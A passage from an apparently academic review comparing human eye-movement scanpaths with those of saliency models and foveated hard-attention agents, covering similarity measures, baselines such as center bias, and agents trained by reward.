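MultiMatch, introduced by Jarodzka, Holmqvist and Nyström in 2010, gives five scores instead of one. It represents a path as a series of arrows, one per saccade, and first simplifies it. *Comparing Scanpaths During Scene Encoding and Recognition*, which used MultiMatch to test scanpath theory, merged saccades shorter than 10% of the screen diagonal with the next one, and merged successive saccades whose directions differed by less than 45 degrees. The method then compares every arrow in one path with every arrow in the other and finds the cheapest route through the resulting table, much like warping. Finally, it scores the matched pairs on five dimensions:

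- Shape is the length of the difference between the two arrows.
- Direction is the angle between them.
- Length is the difference in their lengths.
- Position is the distance between the matched fixations.
- Duration is the difference in how long those fixations lasted.

The method divides each difference by a maximum, such as the picture's diagonal or 180 degrees, and subtracts the result from 1. In the example, the simplification changes nothing because all the saccades are long and the turns are sharp. The person's arrows are (200, 0) and (0, 200), and the agent's are (200, 200) and (0, −200). The first pair differs by 200 pixels and the second by 400, an average of 300. Dividing 300 by the diagonal of 566 pixels gives 0.53, so the shape similarity is 0.47. Direction scores 0.38, because the first arrows are 45 degrees apart and the second point in opposite directions. Length scores 0.93,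 and position scores 0.76 if all three pairs of fixations count. Duration has no score because the example has no durations.

*Comparing Scanpaths During Scene Encoding and Recognition* warns that scores on different dimensions are not comparable, because each has a different maximum. A higher score for saccade length than for direction therefore doesn't show that the agent is better at length. Some scores also vary little in practice. *A comparison of scanpath comparison methods* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) found an average length similarity of 0.91 when the same person saw the same photograph twice, and 0.90 when different people saw different photographs.

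### Recurrence

Recurrence measures count near-coincidences between the paths. For two paths of N fixations, the researcher draws an N by N table and marks cell (i, j) if human fixation i and agent fixation j are within a chosen radius of each other. With a radius of, say, 50 pixels, the example has three marks, at (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). If C is the number of marks, the measures are

- recurrence = 100 × C / N²
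- determinism = 100 × (marks on diagonal lines) / C
- laminarity = 100 × (marks on horizontal lines + marks on vertical lines) / 2C
- center of recurrence mass = 100 × Σ(j − i) / ((N − 1) × C), summed over the marks

A line must contain at least two marks. A diagonal line must run downward to the right, and it means that both viewers looked at the same places in the same order. A horizontal or vertical line means that one viewer stayed at or near a place that the other fixated once. The center of recurrence mass shows whether one path lags behind the other.

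Recurrence in the example is 3 out of 9, or 33%. It would also be 33% if the agent had copied the person exactly, since each of its fixations would still match only one of the person's. The measure reaches 100% only when every fixation in one path is close to every fixation in the other, so its absolute value is hard to interpret. Determinism is 0% for the agent, because none of its saccades repeats one of the person's, but would be 100% for an exact copy. The center of recurrence mass is 0 in both cases. The agent reaches the bottom right one step early and the top right one step late, and the two shifts cancel.

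Determinism depends partly on location, although *Impact of Design Decisions in Scanpath Modeling* (Emami, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as a measure of order that is independent of location. With a 50-pixel radius, an agent that followed the person's route exactly but 60 pixels too far to the right would produce no marks.

### Comparing maps

Attention weights and attribution maps have no order, so researchers who compare them with gaze turn the human fixations into a map too. They mark each fixation on a blank image and usually blur the marks with a bell-shaped filter, often with a standard deviation of one or two degrees of visual angle, to allow for the size of the fovea and eye tracker errors. The person and the agent in the example have identical maps because they fixated the same places equally often.

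A second example shows how the map measures differ. It divides the picture into quarters A, B, C and D, in that order, and leaves out the blur. The human map is then G = (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33). A model predicts the map S = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), which is about right in the top half but too low in the bottom right.

Pearson correlation measures how well high and low values coincide:

CC = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Gᵢ − Ḡ) / √( Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Gᵢ − Ḡ)² )

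S̄ and Ḡ are the averages of the two maps. The correlation can range from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.58. Swapping the two maps or multiplying either one by a positive constant doesn't change it.

Kullback-Leibler divergence treats the maps as probabilities and measures how much information is lost when the model's map stands in for the human one:

KL = Σ Gᵢ · ln(Gᵢ / Sᵢ)

The divergence is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit. The model's map scores 0.28. Swapping the two maps would give a different result, so a paper has to state which one is the reference. The divergence rises sharply when the model misses an area where people looked. If the model gave the bottom right quarter 0.001 instead of 0.1 and moved the rest to the bottom left, the divergence would rise to 1.8. With exactly 0 there, the formula would divide by zero. Programs prevent this by adding a tiny constant, and *CT-ScanGaze*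 (Pham, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The divergence would then be about 11.5, a figure that depends almost entirely on the constant.

Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) needs no human map, only the N fixations themselves. It expresses the model's map in standard deviations from its average and reads off the values at the fixated places:

NSS = (1/N) · Σ (S(fixation) − S̄) / σ

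where σ is the map's standard deviation. The quarters with fixations have values of 1, 1 and −1, so the NSS is 0.33. A score of 0 means that the fixated places are no higher than average on the model's map. There is no fixed maximum. If a map marks exactly the three fixated cells and nothing else, it scores 0.58 on the four quarters, but 11.5 on a grid of 400 small cells, because the marked cells then stand out much more.

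The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the map separates fixated places from control places, which are those without fixations. The researcher chooses a threshold and calculates the share of fixated places above it (the true positive rate) and the share of control places above it (the false positive rate). Plotting these two rates as the threshold is lowered gives a curve. The area under it is the chance that a fixated place has a higher value on the map than a control place, with ties counting half. Tatler and colleagues used this score to judge salience. In the example, the only control is the bottom left quarter. Two of the three fixated quarters have higher values and the third ties, so the AUC is 2.5 / 3 = 0.83.

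AUC uses only the ranking of a map's values, so a map with values of 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24 would get the same 0.83, even though it is nearly uniform. The score also depends on the choice of control places. One version uses all the pixels that nobody fixated, another uses random places from the whole image, and the "shuffled" version uses places that people fixated in other pictures. The shuffled version reduces how much center bias alone can raise a map's score.

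Earth mover's distance gives credit for a near miss even when the maps have not been blurred, unlike these four measures. It treats one map as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn it into the other map, where work is the amount moved times the distance. If a model shifted all three fixations by 30 pixels, the earth mover's distance would be 30 pixels, while the correlation between the unblurred maps would be close to 0.

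### How the settings change the result

*Vision toolkit part 3* points out that researchers discuss choices such as grid size too little, given how much they affect results. In the first example, the string-edit distance depends on the grid size. Suppose the agent's fixations are all 30 pixels too far to the right. If one cell covers the whole picture, both paths become AAA and the distance is 0. With four cells, the distance is 2, as before. With 20-pixel cells, the two paths share no letters and the distance is 3, the maximum for three-letter words.

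*Behind the Machine's Gaze* (2022) cites a 1995 study by Choi and colleagues as evidence that string-edit distance is robust to changes in image resolution, and *FixaTons* cites the same study as evidence that it is robust to changes in the number of regions. That may be true for moderate changes, but hardly for extreme ones like these. Anderson and colleagues call the choice of grid or radius extremely important and recommend a radius about the size of the fovea or the area just around it. The *Vision toolkit* review suggests using smaller grid cells in parts of the picture where there is more to see.

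Including fixation duration can change which scanpaths count as similar. To include it, researchers repeat each letter in proportion to the length of the fixation, so longer fixations count for more. Suppose two people both follow the path ABD, but one fixates for 200, 200 and 400 milliseconds and the other for 200, 400 and 200. Without durations, their paths are identical. With one letter per 100 milliseconds, they become AABBDDDD and AABBBBDD, which are two edits apart. Wang and colleagues ignored duration when they calculated ScanMatch, while Pham and colleagues define ScanMatch both with and without it. Maps can also either count all fixations equally or weight them by duration.

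Scanpaths are harder to compare when a person and a machine make different numbers of fixations. An agent that looks only once, at (300, 100), has a string-edit distance of 2 from the person, because two letters have to be deleted, and a warping distance of 200 + 0 + 200 = 400 pixels. The original agent, which visited all three places but swapped the last two, got the same scores. Warping tends to overestimate the similarity between a short path and a long one, because one fixation can match many. Linear distance would give the two agents different scores, because the shorter path has no fixation close to the person's first or last.

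Many researchers cut the longer path to the length of the shorter one. The recurrence measures of Anderson and colleagues require this, and *Pathformer3D* truncates its 30 predicted fixations to the length of the human path. If the person and the original agent had both stopped after two fixations, their string-edit distance would be 1 and their warping distance 200, so cutting paths early can improve the scores for the same behavior. Cutting also hides whether a model stops looking at the right time, and it can change statistical results. When the same person saw the same picture twice for 10 seconds, Anderson and colleagues found no similarity in MultiMatch direction beyond the separate effects of person and picture. They did find additional similarity when they analyzed only the first three seconds.

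MultiMatch accepts paths of different lengths, but it simplifies them before comparing them, which removes fixations. When Pham and colleagues applied it to recordings of radiologists reading CT scans, the average path shrank from 543 fixations to 222. In tests for *Comparing Scanpaths During Scene Encoding and Recognition*, changing the simplification thresholds made no significant difference to the results, but those paths had about ten fixations. An agent that makes only four fixations has three saccades, so merging even one into another would remove a third of them.

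Scores also depend on units and averaging. Doubling a picture's width and height doubles a warping distance measured in pixels, so readers can't compare such distances across datasets without knowing the image sizes. When several people viewed a picture and a model produced several paths for it, *Pathformer3D* averages the scores over all pairs of human and predicted paths. Wang and colleagues also report a "best" score, which uses only the closest human path for each prediction. One of the four models they tested had the lowest average Sequence Score but the second-highest best score. A best score also tends to rise with the number of human viewers, because each prediction is compared with more paths.

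### Choosing a measure

Anderson and colleagues compared 15 measures on the same recordings. They showed 27 people photographs for 10 seconds each and later showed the same photographs again, mixed with new ones. By nearly all the measures, paths on the same picture were more alike than paths on different pictures. The measures varied much more in how well they detected that paths from the same person were more alike than paths from different people. On an effect-size scale where 0.02 is small, 0.13 medium and 0.26 large, ScanMatch reached 0.32, determinism 0.26, linear distance 0.17 and string-edit distance only 0.04.

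This favors ScanMatch over plain string-edit distance for studies of individuals. It matters less for comparisons with machines, which usually test whether a model resembles viewers in general. The measures' settings may also explain part of the ranking. Fixation overlap, which counts the moments when both viewers look at about the same place, did well, with an effect of 0.23. But its radius was 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.9 for the recurrence measures, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that the larger radius helped.

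Measures can also be tested against human judgment. Wang and colleagues asked ten researchers with eye-tracking experience to look at 40 charts, each with one person's scanpath, and rank five other paths by similarity to it. Four came from models and one from another person. The Sequence Score and ScanMatch agreed with the rankings, but warping, scaled time-delay embedding and MultiMatch often contradicted them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the white space in charts, where a fixation can be only a few pixels from a label and still miss it. The finding may not hold for photographs. The researchers were also judging drawings of the paths, and some said they paid attention to how crowded the lines looked, which none of these measures is designed to capture.

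Mathôt, Cristino and colleagues explain in *A simple way to estimate similarity between pairs of eye movement sequences* that researchers can use similarity measures to group similar paths or detect differences between sets of paths. A single value, such as a warping distance of 400 pixels, means little without a comparison, such as the distance between two people's scanpaths. The choice of measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. The table gives the agent's results in the three-fixation example, with equal durations assumed in the last row.

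| Question | Suitable measures | Result for the agent | What they ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent move its gaze as people do? | Saccade length, turning angle | Average of 241 pixels against 200; 135° against 90° | Where the fixations are |
| Does it look at the same places overall? | Correlation, Kullback-Leibler divergence, linear distance | 1; 0; 100 out of 100 | Order |
| Does a model's map single out the places people fixate? | NSS, AUC | 0.58 and 1 on four cells | Order; AUC also ignores the size of differences |
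| Does it visit the same regions in the same order? | String-edit distance, ScanMatch | 2 edits; 0.67 or 0.47, depending on the gap penalty | Exact position; duration, unless letters repeat |
| Does it follow the same route at its own pace? | Dynamic time warping | 400 pixels | Duration; much of the difference in path length |
| Does it repeat short stretches of the human path? | Determinism, time-delay embedding with k = 2 | 0%; 241 pixels | When in the path the stretch occurs |
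| In which respect do the paths differ? | MultiMatch | Shape 0.47, direction 0.38, length 0.93, position 0.76 | Small saccades, after simplification |
| Does it look at the same place at the same moment, as in a film? | Fixation overlap | 33% of the time | Matches that come early or late |

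## When does a high similarity score mislead?

An agent can get a good similarity score without responding to the picture at all. In the three-fixation example, each of the person's fixations is 141 pixels from the center of the picture, so an agent that looks at the center, (200, 200), three times has a warping distance of 424 pixels. The agent that visited all three places but swapped the last two did only slightly better, with 400. For an agent that looks at the corner, (0, 0), three times, the distances are 141, 316 and 424 pixels, a total of 882. The agent that swapped two places therefore seems quite human-like when compared with the corner agent, but not when compared with the center agent.

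### Center bias

The center of a picture is a good guess for where people will look because their fixations cluster there on most pictures. *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* (Mairon and Ben-Shahar, 2025) tested whether the cluster moves with the picture. Twenty students viewed 360 photographs, each centered 3.4, 6.8 or 10.2 degrees to the left or right of the marker where their eyes started. Their first few fixations still favored the center of the photograph, although the distance from the marker affected the result. Researchers therefore can't remove the bias just by moving the picture or the marker, and have to allow for it in the scores.

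Kümmerer and Bethge (2021), in *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction*, found that many published models do worse than center bias alone. They used MIT1003, a set of 1,003 photographs that 15 people viewed for three seconds each. Their center-bias baseline predicts the fixations on one photograph from a smoothed map of the fixations on all the others, so it uses no information about the photograph itself. It reached an AUC of 0.80, while nine published scanpath models, run with their original salience maps, scored between 0.47 and 0.79. *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search* likewise notes that simple models of center bias have outperformed more complex models that leave it out.

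### A test on small pictures

Pan and colleagues examined the problem for hard-attention agents, using the Gaze-CIFAR-10 dataset. The original CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels and showing one object, such as an airplane, a dog or a truck. Li, Xue and Su (2025), in *Gaze-Guided Learning*, enlarged the pictures to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with software that fills in plausible detail, then recorded the gaze of 20 people as they viewed each picture for five seconds in a virtual-reality headset.

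Pan and colleagues compared agents with people on 9,116 of these pictures. They reduced each recording to 12 fixations, to match the agents' 12 glimpses, and placed all coordinates in a 224-by-224-pixel frame. People's fixations averaged 59 pixels from the center of this frame, whereas points scattered evenly over it would average 86.

The agents learned only to name the object. Pan and colleagues trained them with 12 sizes of sharp patch, from 2 to 32 pixels wide, in three settings: the patch alone, with a moderate blurry surround, and with a larger surround. The table compares some of these agents with fixed policies. Path length is the total distance the gaze travels, in pixels.

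| Policy | Accuracy | Warping distance | NSS | AUC | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scanpath compared with itself | – | 0 | 6.05 | 0.995 | 430 |
| Always center | – | 702 | 1.15 | 0.652 | 0 |
| Always corner | – | 2,024 | −0.05 | 0.541 | 0 |
| Agent, 20-pixel patch, large surround | 56.5% | 784 | 0.40 | 0.653 | 124 |
| Agent, 8-pixel patch, moderate surround | 58.5% | 836 | 0.40 | 0.681 | 191 |
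| Agent, 12-pixel patch, no surround | 61.3% | 917 | 0.44 | 0.690 | 210 |
| Agent, 8-pixel patch, no surround | 65.3% | 987 | 0.43 | 0.669 | 330 |

A gaze fixed on the center has a smaller warping distance from human scanpaths than any agent that Pan and colleagues list among their key settings. The best of those agents, at 784 pixels, also moves its gaze the least, less than a third as far as a person does. Its advantage over the other agents therefore probably comes from staying near the center.

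Pan and colleagues propose the Gaze Consistency Score (GCS) to correct for this. It combines warping distance, ScanMatch, NSS and AUC. For each measure M, it first rescales the agent's result so that the corner policy gets 0 and a human scanpath compared with itself gets 1:

M̃ = (M − M_corner) / (M_self − M_corner)

It then subtracts the rescaled result of the center policy, averages over the four measures and adds a bonus for human-like movement:

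GCS = ¼ · Σ (M̃ − M̃_center) + 0.1 · exp(−d/τ)

Here d is the typical relative difference between the agent and people on six statistics, including path length, average saccade length and how much of the picture the gaze covers. The constant τ sets how quickly the bonus shrinks as d grows. In the three-fixation example, the agent's warping distance of 400 rescales to (400 − 882) / (0 − 882) = 0.55. The center policy's distance rescales to 0.52, and subtracting this from the agent's score leaves only 0.03.

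The highest GCS, 0.029, went to the agent with an 8-pixel patch and a moderate surround. Agents with very small patches moved a lot but gained little evidence about the object. Agents with very wide views could recognize the object with little movement, and their GCS was often negative. Pan and colleagues call the range between these a "peripheral sweet spot", where an agent has to look around but sees enough of the surroundings to choose well where to look next. The most accurate agent had the same 8-pixel patch but no surround, and its GCS was only 0.006. Accuracy and GCS were only modestly correlated across agents, so picking the most accurate agent would not reliably find the most human-like one.

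The study makes a convincing case that raw scores on this dataset are inflated, but its evidence for the sweet spot is much weaker. The top agent's GCS is only 0.029, while an exact copy of every human scanpath would get about 0.75. The 0.029 also includes the movement bonus, which can be as large as 0.1. On the rescaled measures, the agent is 0.07 below the center policy for warping distance, 0.12 below it for NSS and 0.06 above it for AUC. Its average difference from the center policy across all four measures could be positive only if its score on the fourth, ScanMatch, were above about 0.42. The center policy gets 0.30 on ScanMatch, and Gazeformer, a model trained on human gaze, gets only 0.35 on this dataset. The top agent's positive GCS therefore almost certainly comes from the bonus.

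An agent can earn that bonus without looking at the right things, because the statistics describe movement over the whole set of pictures. Pan and colleagues report that the same agent ranks first when the weight of the bonus varies from 0 to 0.5. The ranking may therefore be sound, but with a weight of 0 that agent would very likely score below the center policy.

The benefit of peripheral vision also rests on a small difference. An agent with a 12-pixel patch and no surround had a GCS of 0.026, just 0.003 below the winner's. Pan and colleagues trained each agent in the main comparison with a single random seed, and they say the sweet spot should be treated as a hypothesis about this setting, not a general law of human gaze.

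The upper reference is also a problem because a scanpath always matches itself, so a "human" score of 1 doesn't show how well one person's gaze matches another's. Li and colleagues describe one gaze trajectory per picture. If that is all they recorded, agreement between people can't be calculated from their data. A GCS of 0.029 might therefore be a tenth of what a second person would score, or a much larger share.

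*EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes a later agent from the same group that looks around more randomly when its predictions are changing. One version reached a GCS of 0.080, higher than Gazeformer's 0.068, though it had never trained on gaze. Yet Gazeformer had a much smaller warping distance (669 against 825) and a slightly better ScanMatch score, while the new agent was only slightly ahead on NSS and AUC. If the references are the same as in the earlier study, Gazeformer leads on the four measures combined, and the movement bonus puts the new agent ahead. The new agent's warping distance is still worse than the center policy's 702.

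### How a wrong model can beat the true one

Because people differ from one another, a model can score higher than one that behaves more like them, and subtracting a baseline doesn't fix this. Suppose people look left first in 60% of trials and right in 40%, and a researcher counts how often a model's choice matches a person's. A model that always looks left matches in 60% of trials. A model that behaves exactly as people do, looking left at random 60% of the time, matches in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, because it sometimes looks right when the person looks left, and vice versa.

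Kümmerer and Bethge showed that the same thing happens with ScanMatch and MultiMatch. They simulated viewers who look at four objects in a fixed order but sometimes jump to a random one, and compared the simulated scanpaths with those of several models. One model was the process that had generated the data, and the others made fewer random jumps or none. With 10,000 scanpaths of eight fixations each, the model that never jumped at random scored 7 to 8% higher than the one that had generated the data.

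A path through the places people typically look can match the average person's path more closely than another real person's does. A model can therefore raise its score by always producing that path, even though real people's paths would vary more. If a model scores above the human ceiling on a measure that rewards this, it may simply vary less than people do.

Some researchers generate several paths per picture and keep only the one most similar to the human path. This reduced the advantage of the wrong models in the simulation, but at least one of them still beat the true model however many paths Kümmerer and Bethge generated. It also introduces a new weakness, because a model with eight attempts per picture could produce absurd paths half of the time with almost no drop in its score.

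The settings of a measure can also decide which model wins. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* compares three models of people searching for an object, using two edit distances, one that assigns letters by grid cell and one that assigns them by clusters of fixations. When the object was present, the competing model GazeXplain won on the grid version (1.98 against 2.21), while DeepGaze3.5-VL won on the cluster version (1.67 against 2.10). Either result alone would make the ranking look more secure than it is.

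### Scoring the next fixation

Kümmerer and Bethge recommend scoring the probability that a model gives to what people actually did. In the left-right example, the score for each trial is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the side the person chose. For the true model, the average is

0.6 · log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 · log₂ 0.4 = −0.97 bits

and for a model that predicts left with 90% probability, it is

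0.6 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.4 · log₂ 0.1 = −1.42 bits

Values closer to 0 are better. This average is called the log-likelihood, and it reverses the ranking by matches.

| Probability of left in the model | Matches | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −1.00 |
| 60% (the true model) | 52% | −0.97 |
| 90% | 58% | −1.42 |
| 100% | 60% | −∞ |

No wrong model can win on average. If people follow the probabilities p and the model predicts q, the expected log-likelihood is

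Σ p · log₂ q = −H(p) − KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of people's choices, measures how unpredictable those choices are and doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), is 0 only for the true model. In the example, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and the 90% model adds a divergence of 0.45 bits because it is too confident.

For a scanpath, the model predicts one fixation at a time. It receives the picture and the person's fixations so far, and produces a probability for every possible next location. The researcher records the probability at the place where the person looked next, adds that fixation to the history and repeats the procedure. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying these values gives the probability of the whole path:

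p(f₁, …, fₙ) = p(f₁) · p(f₂ | f₁) · … · p(fₙ | f₁, …, fₙ₋₁)

Scoring one fixation at a time also makes the comparison fairer. In the three-fixation example, the person's second fixation is at the top right and the agent's is at the bottom right. They then choose their third fixations from different places after seeing different things, so it isn't clear what a mismatch between those fixations means. Scoring one fixation at a time would put the model at the top right, like the person, before it predicts the third. But the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the paths it generates alone look human. *Human Scanpath Prediction in Target-Present Visual Search with Semantic-Foveal Bayesian Attention* (2025) therefore reports both kinds of score.

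Information gain is the difference between a model's log-likelihood and that of a baseline. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) defines it for N fixations xᵢ on images Iᵢ as

IG = (1/N) · Σ [ log₂ p_model(xᵢ | Iᵢ) − log₂ p_baseline(xᵢ) ]

For scanpaths, the model's probability also depends on the earlier fixations. A gain of one bit means the model typically gives fixated places twice as much probability as the baseline does. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) argues that the baseline should be center bias, not a uniform map, if the question is how the picture itself affects gaze. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. On MIT1003, the neural network SaltiNet gained 0.72 bits per fixation over a uniform map, but center bias alone gained 0.91, so SaltiNet did worse than center bias by 0.19 bits per fixation.

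Log-likelihood heavily penalizes a model that is confident and wrong. IOR-ROI-LSTM, another network, had an AUC of 0.74 on the same photographs but an information gain of −48 bits per fixation, presumably because it gave almost no probability to many places where people looked. AUC misses such errors because it uses only the ranking of places.

This method doesn't work directly for agents that output single points. Such an agent in effect gives its chosen point a probability of 1 and everything else 0, and since people almost never fixate exactly that point, the log-likelihood is minus infinity. Kümmerer and Bethge handle these models by placing a bell-shaped bump around each predicted point and calculating AUC and NSS from the resulting map. AUC then depends only on how far the person's fixation is from the predicted point. NSS also depends on the bump's width, and Kümmerer and Bethge chose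 a width that gave high scores. They don't calculate information gain for these models, because the models don't specify a width.

Many hard-attention agents draw their next location from a bell-shaped distribution, so a researcher could use it to assign a probability to any location. But the width of that distribution is set to make the agent explore. In the agent of Mnih and colleagues it is fixed, and in EVA it depends on how much the agent's recent prediction errors have changed. Neither width estimates how much people vary. The distribution also has only one peak, so if people look at either of two faces on opposite sides of a picture, it can't cover both faces without also giving probability to the space between them. A poor log-likelihood could therefore come from the shape of the distribution, even if the agent chooses sensible places to look.

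A researcher could instead run the agent many times on the same picture and turn its fixations into a map, but the map would depend on the number of runs and the amount of blur. The agent must also be able to continue from fixations it didn't choose, and Kümmerer and Bethge excluded the PathGAN model because it can't. For these reasons, studies of task-trained agents still rely mostly on similarity measures and need good controls.

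### The minimum controls

The center policy is the easiest control to add. A researcher scores a path that stays in the middle, with the same number of fixations and the same settings as the agent. If the agent does no better, its score is no evidence that it looks where people look, though it may have learned something about the task.

An other-image baseline is stricter because it keeps more of what human gaze has in common across pictures. *Directing gaze to maximize surface color information from natural scenes* describes one for sets of fixations, which replaces the fixations on each scene with an equally large sample from all the scenes. For scanpaths, researchers can use a whole human path from another picture. That path has human saccade lengths, a human fixation order and the usual center bias, but it is unrelated to the picture being tested. This baseline matters for measures such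 as MultiMatch's length similarity, which was high in Anderson and colleagues' study even between different people viewing different photographs.

Shuffling the order of the fixations tests whether a match depends on the sequence or only on the places. In the three-fixation example, the person's three places can be visited in six orders, with warping distances of 0, 400, 400, 483, 483 and 566 pixels from the original path, an average of 389. The agent's distance of 400 is slightly worse than average, so it found the right places but showed no sign of following the person's order. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* reports a similar test on human fixations. After shuffling, the model predicted the early fixations about as well as before and the later ones less well, so it had learned something about order.

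Pan and colleagues also shuffled the order of the agents' own fixations and measured how often the agents still recognized the object. The accuracy of Mnih and colleagues' agent fell only from 61.6% to 61.3%, so the order hardly affected its decisions. EVA's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 71.3%, which suggests that order affects EVA's accuracy, though some of the loss may arise because the shuffled sequences differ from those it saw in training. With random locations, EVA still reached 70.5%, almost as high as with its own locations shuffled.

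To estimate a human ceiling, researchers have to compare different people. Kümmerer and Bethge predict each person's fixations from a smoothed map of everyone else's fixations on the same picture, mixed with some center bias and a small uniform component. On MIT1003, this gives an information gain of 1.22 bits per fixation. When the map also includes the fixations of the person it is predicting, the gain rises to 1.86. Including a person's own fixations therefore raises the apparent ceiling by about half, even when 14 other people contribute to the map. The upper reference in the Gaze-CIFAR-10 study is based entirely on comparing people with themselves.

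Scores are easier to interpret with a center baseline and a ceiling. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* rescales each measure so that center bias is 0 and the human ceiling is 1. *DeepGaze II* (2016) uses this kind of scale and reports that its model accounts for 87% of the information gain that other people's fixations provide. It also notes that a model can exceed the ceiling on some images. A map built from a limited number of people only estimates where others will look, and a good model may predict this better.

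The ceiling must also be based on the same information as the model. On CAT2000, a set of 2,000 varied pictures, Kümmerer and Bethge tested a model that uses only the eye's current position and how far people tend to jump, with no information about the picture. Its AUC was 0.897, higher than the 0.885 of a map made from other people's fixations. The map reflects what is in the picture but not where the viewer has just looked. For a similarity measure such as ScanMatch, the ceiling is the average score between the scanpaths of two different people, although a model whose scanpaths vary too little can exceed that too.

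Finally, researchers should train each agent several times. Training starts from random values and involves random choices, so agents with the same design can learn to behave differently. Running one trained agent repeatedly shows how much its scanpaths vary, but not whether training the same design again would produce a similar agent.

Pan and colleagues fixed the random seed in all the experiments with EVA, and trained only a few agents with additional seeds in the earlier study. Both studies include what appears to be the same design, with an 8-pixel patch and a moderate surround, so comparing the two results gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 58.5% and 58.2%. The warping distance rose from 836 to 945 pixels, and NSS and AUC also got worse, yet the GCS nearly doubled from 0.029 to 0.057. Differences in training or scoring between the studies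 may explain some of this change, but it is about nine times the 0.003 difference between the best agent with peripheral vision and the best one without it.

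## Do agents with a narrow field of view learn to look at scenes as people do?

Agents that see only a small part of a picture sharply can learn to look at the same kinds of things as people, even if they never train on human gaze. One agent from 2026 looks at text and important objects about as often as human viewers do, though less often at people. The way such agents move their gaze may be less humanlike. Another agent from 2026 makes longer saccades than people and doesn't share their tendency to follow a long saccade with a series of short ones.

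### Learning where to look from a reward

At each step t, the agent of Mnih and colleagues combines its glimpse and the glimpse's coordinates into a vector gₜ, which it uses to update its memory from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ. An action network uses hₜ to produce the task output, such as the name of a digit. A location network uses hₜ to output a point, and the agent's fixation policy is to draw its next location lₜ from a bell-shaped distribution around that point.

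When the task is to name a digit, the agent receives a single reward at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each internal value would change the error. That doesn't work for the location network, because the error can't pass back through a random draw and a hard crop. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained this network with REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent tries out locations, and the algorithm makes those that preceded a better result than usual more probable and the others less probable. The direction of the update is

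∇J ≈ (1/M) · Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(lₜ | what the agent has seen) · (Rᵢ − b)

J is the reward the agent can expect, M is the number of practice runs, Rᵢ is the reward in run i, and π is the probability that the policy gave to the location the agent chose. The baseline b is an estimate of the usual reward. Subtracting it makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

Suppose the agent aims a glimpse 100 pixels from the left edge, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and the glimpse lands at 112. For a Gaussian policy, the gradient of log π with respect to the aim is (112 − 100) / 10² = 0.12. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, a correct answer gives an update of 0.12 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.048, which moves the aim right, toward 112. A wrong answer gives 0.12 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.072, which moves it left. Every glimpse in a run gets the same credit, including useless ones, so the agent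 needs many runs to learn which ones helped. The rest of the network learns by ordinary backpropagation from the correct label.

The method works well when an image contains distractions. Mnih and colleagues placed a digit at a random position in a 60 by 60 pixel image and added four fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses, the agent misclassified 5.23% of the images, compared with 7.83% for a convolutional network of about the same size that saw the whole image. They also trained an agent to catch a falling ball in a simple video game. The best version succeeded about 85% of the time and had learned to track the ball near the bottom of the screen, although it was rewarded only for catches. They didn't compare either agent with human gaze.

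*Behind the Machine's Gaze* made that comparison in 2022 with a model called NeVA, which learns without REINFORCE. NeVA blends a sharp and a blurred copy of the picture:

what the model sees = G · sharp + (1 − G) · blurred

G is a smooth bump centered on the fixation, about as wide as the human fovea. A small shift in the bump causes only a small change in the input, so the error can be backpropagated to the fixation's coordinates. The error comes from a network already trained either to classify small pictures into ten categories or to reconstruct them.

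On MIT1003, the photographs that Kümmerer and Bethge also used, the version of NeVA guided by classification had an average string-edit distance of 4.30 from people over ten fixations. Two people differed by 3.74, and a center baseline differed from people by 4.99. NeVA therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the baseline and human scores. This probably overstates its performance, because the baseline drew its points at random around the center, and random variation lowers similarity scores. NeVA also used the rate of forgetting earlier fixations that worked best on MIT1003 itself. With the same rate, it again came closer to people than the center baseline did on two other datasets.

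NeVA also gave early evidence that limited vision makes scanpaths more human-like. A variant that could try many fixation positions before choosing one produced less human-like scanpaths on MIT1003. *Behind the Machine's Gaze* attributes this to exploration, since a viewer with blurry peripheral vision sometimes has to look at a place to find out what is there. The variant also searched for each fixation separately instead of using a trained policy, so the blur may not explain the whole difference. The task also affected where the variant looked. When a classifier with 1,000 specific categories guided it, it looked almost only at the object that the classifier had named, such as a dumbbell and the arm holding it.

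### An agent rewarded for describing the scene

People who are just looking at a picture are unlikely to be trying to name one object. Murlidaran and colleagues propose that people in free viewing are trying to understand the scene. Their task-optimization account holds that people look where they do because they have learned to explore scenes in the way that makes them most accurate at some perceptual task. If so, an agent with human-like foveation and the right task should develop human-like fixations on its own.

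Their agent uses Ovis2.5, a compact VLM, to describe the picture in a sentence. After each fixation, the VLM writes several descriptions of the partly blurred picture, and a second language model turns them into vectors. The cosine similarity between these vectors and those for the fully sharp picture shows how much the VLM has understood. The reward for fixation j is the improvement over the best similarity so far:

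R(j) = CS(j) − max CS(k), over all k < j

Suppose the similarity is 0.50 at the starting point and 0.70, 0.65 and 0.75 after the first, second and third fixations. The rewards are 0.20, 0 and 0.05, because a negative result counts as 0. The researchers divide each reward by the largest improvement possible for that picture, so that hard and easy pictures count equally.

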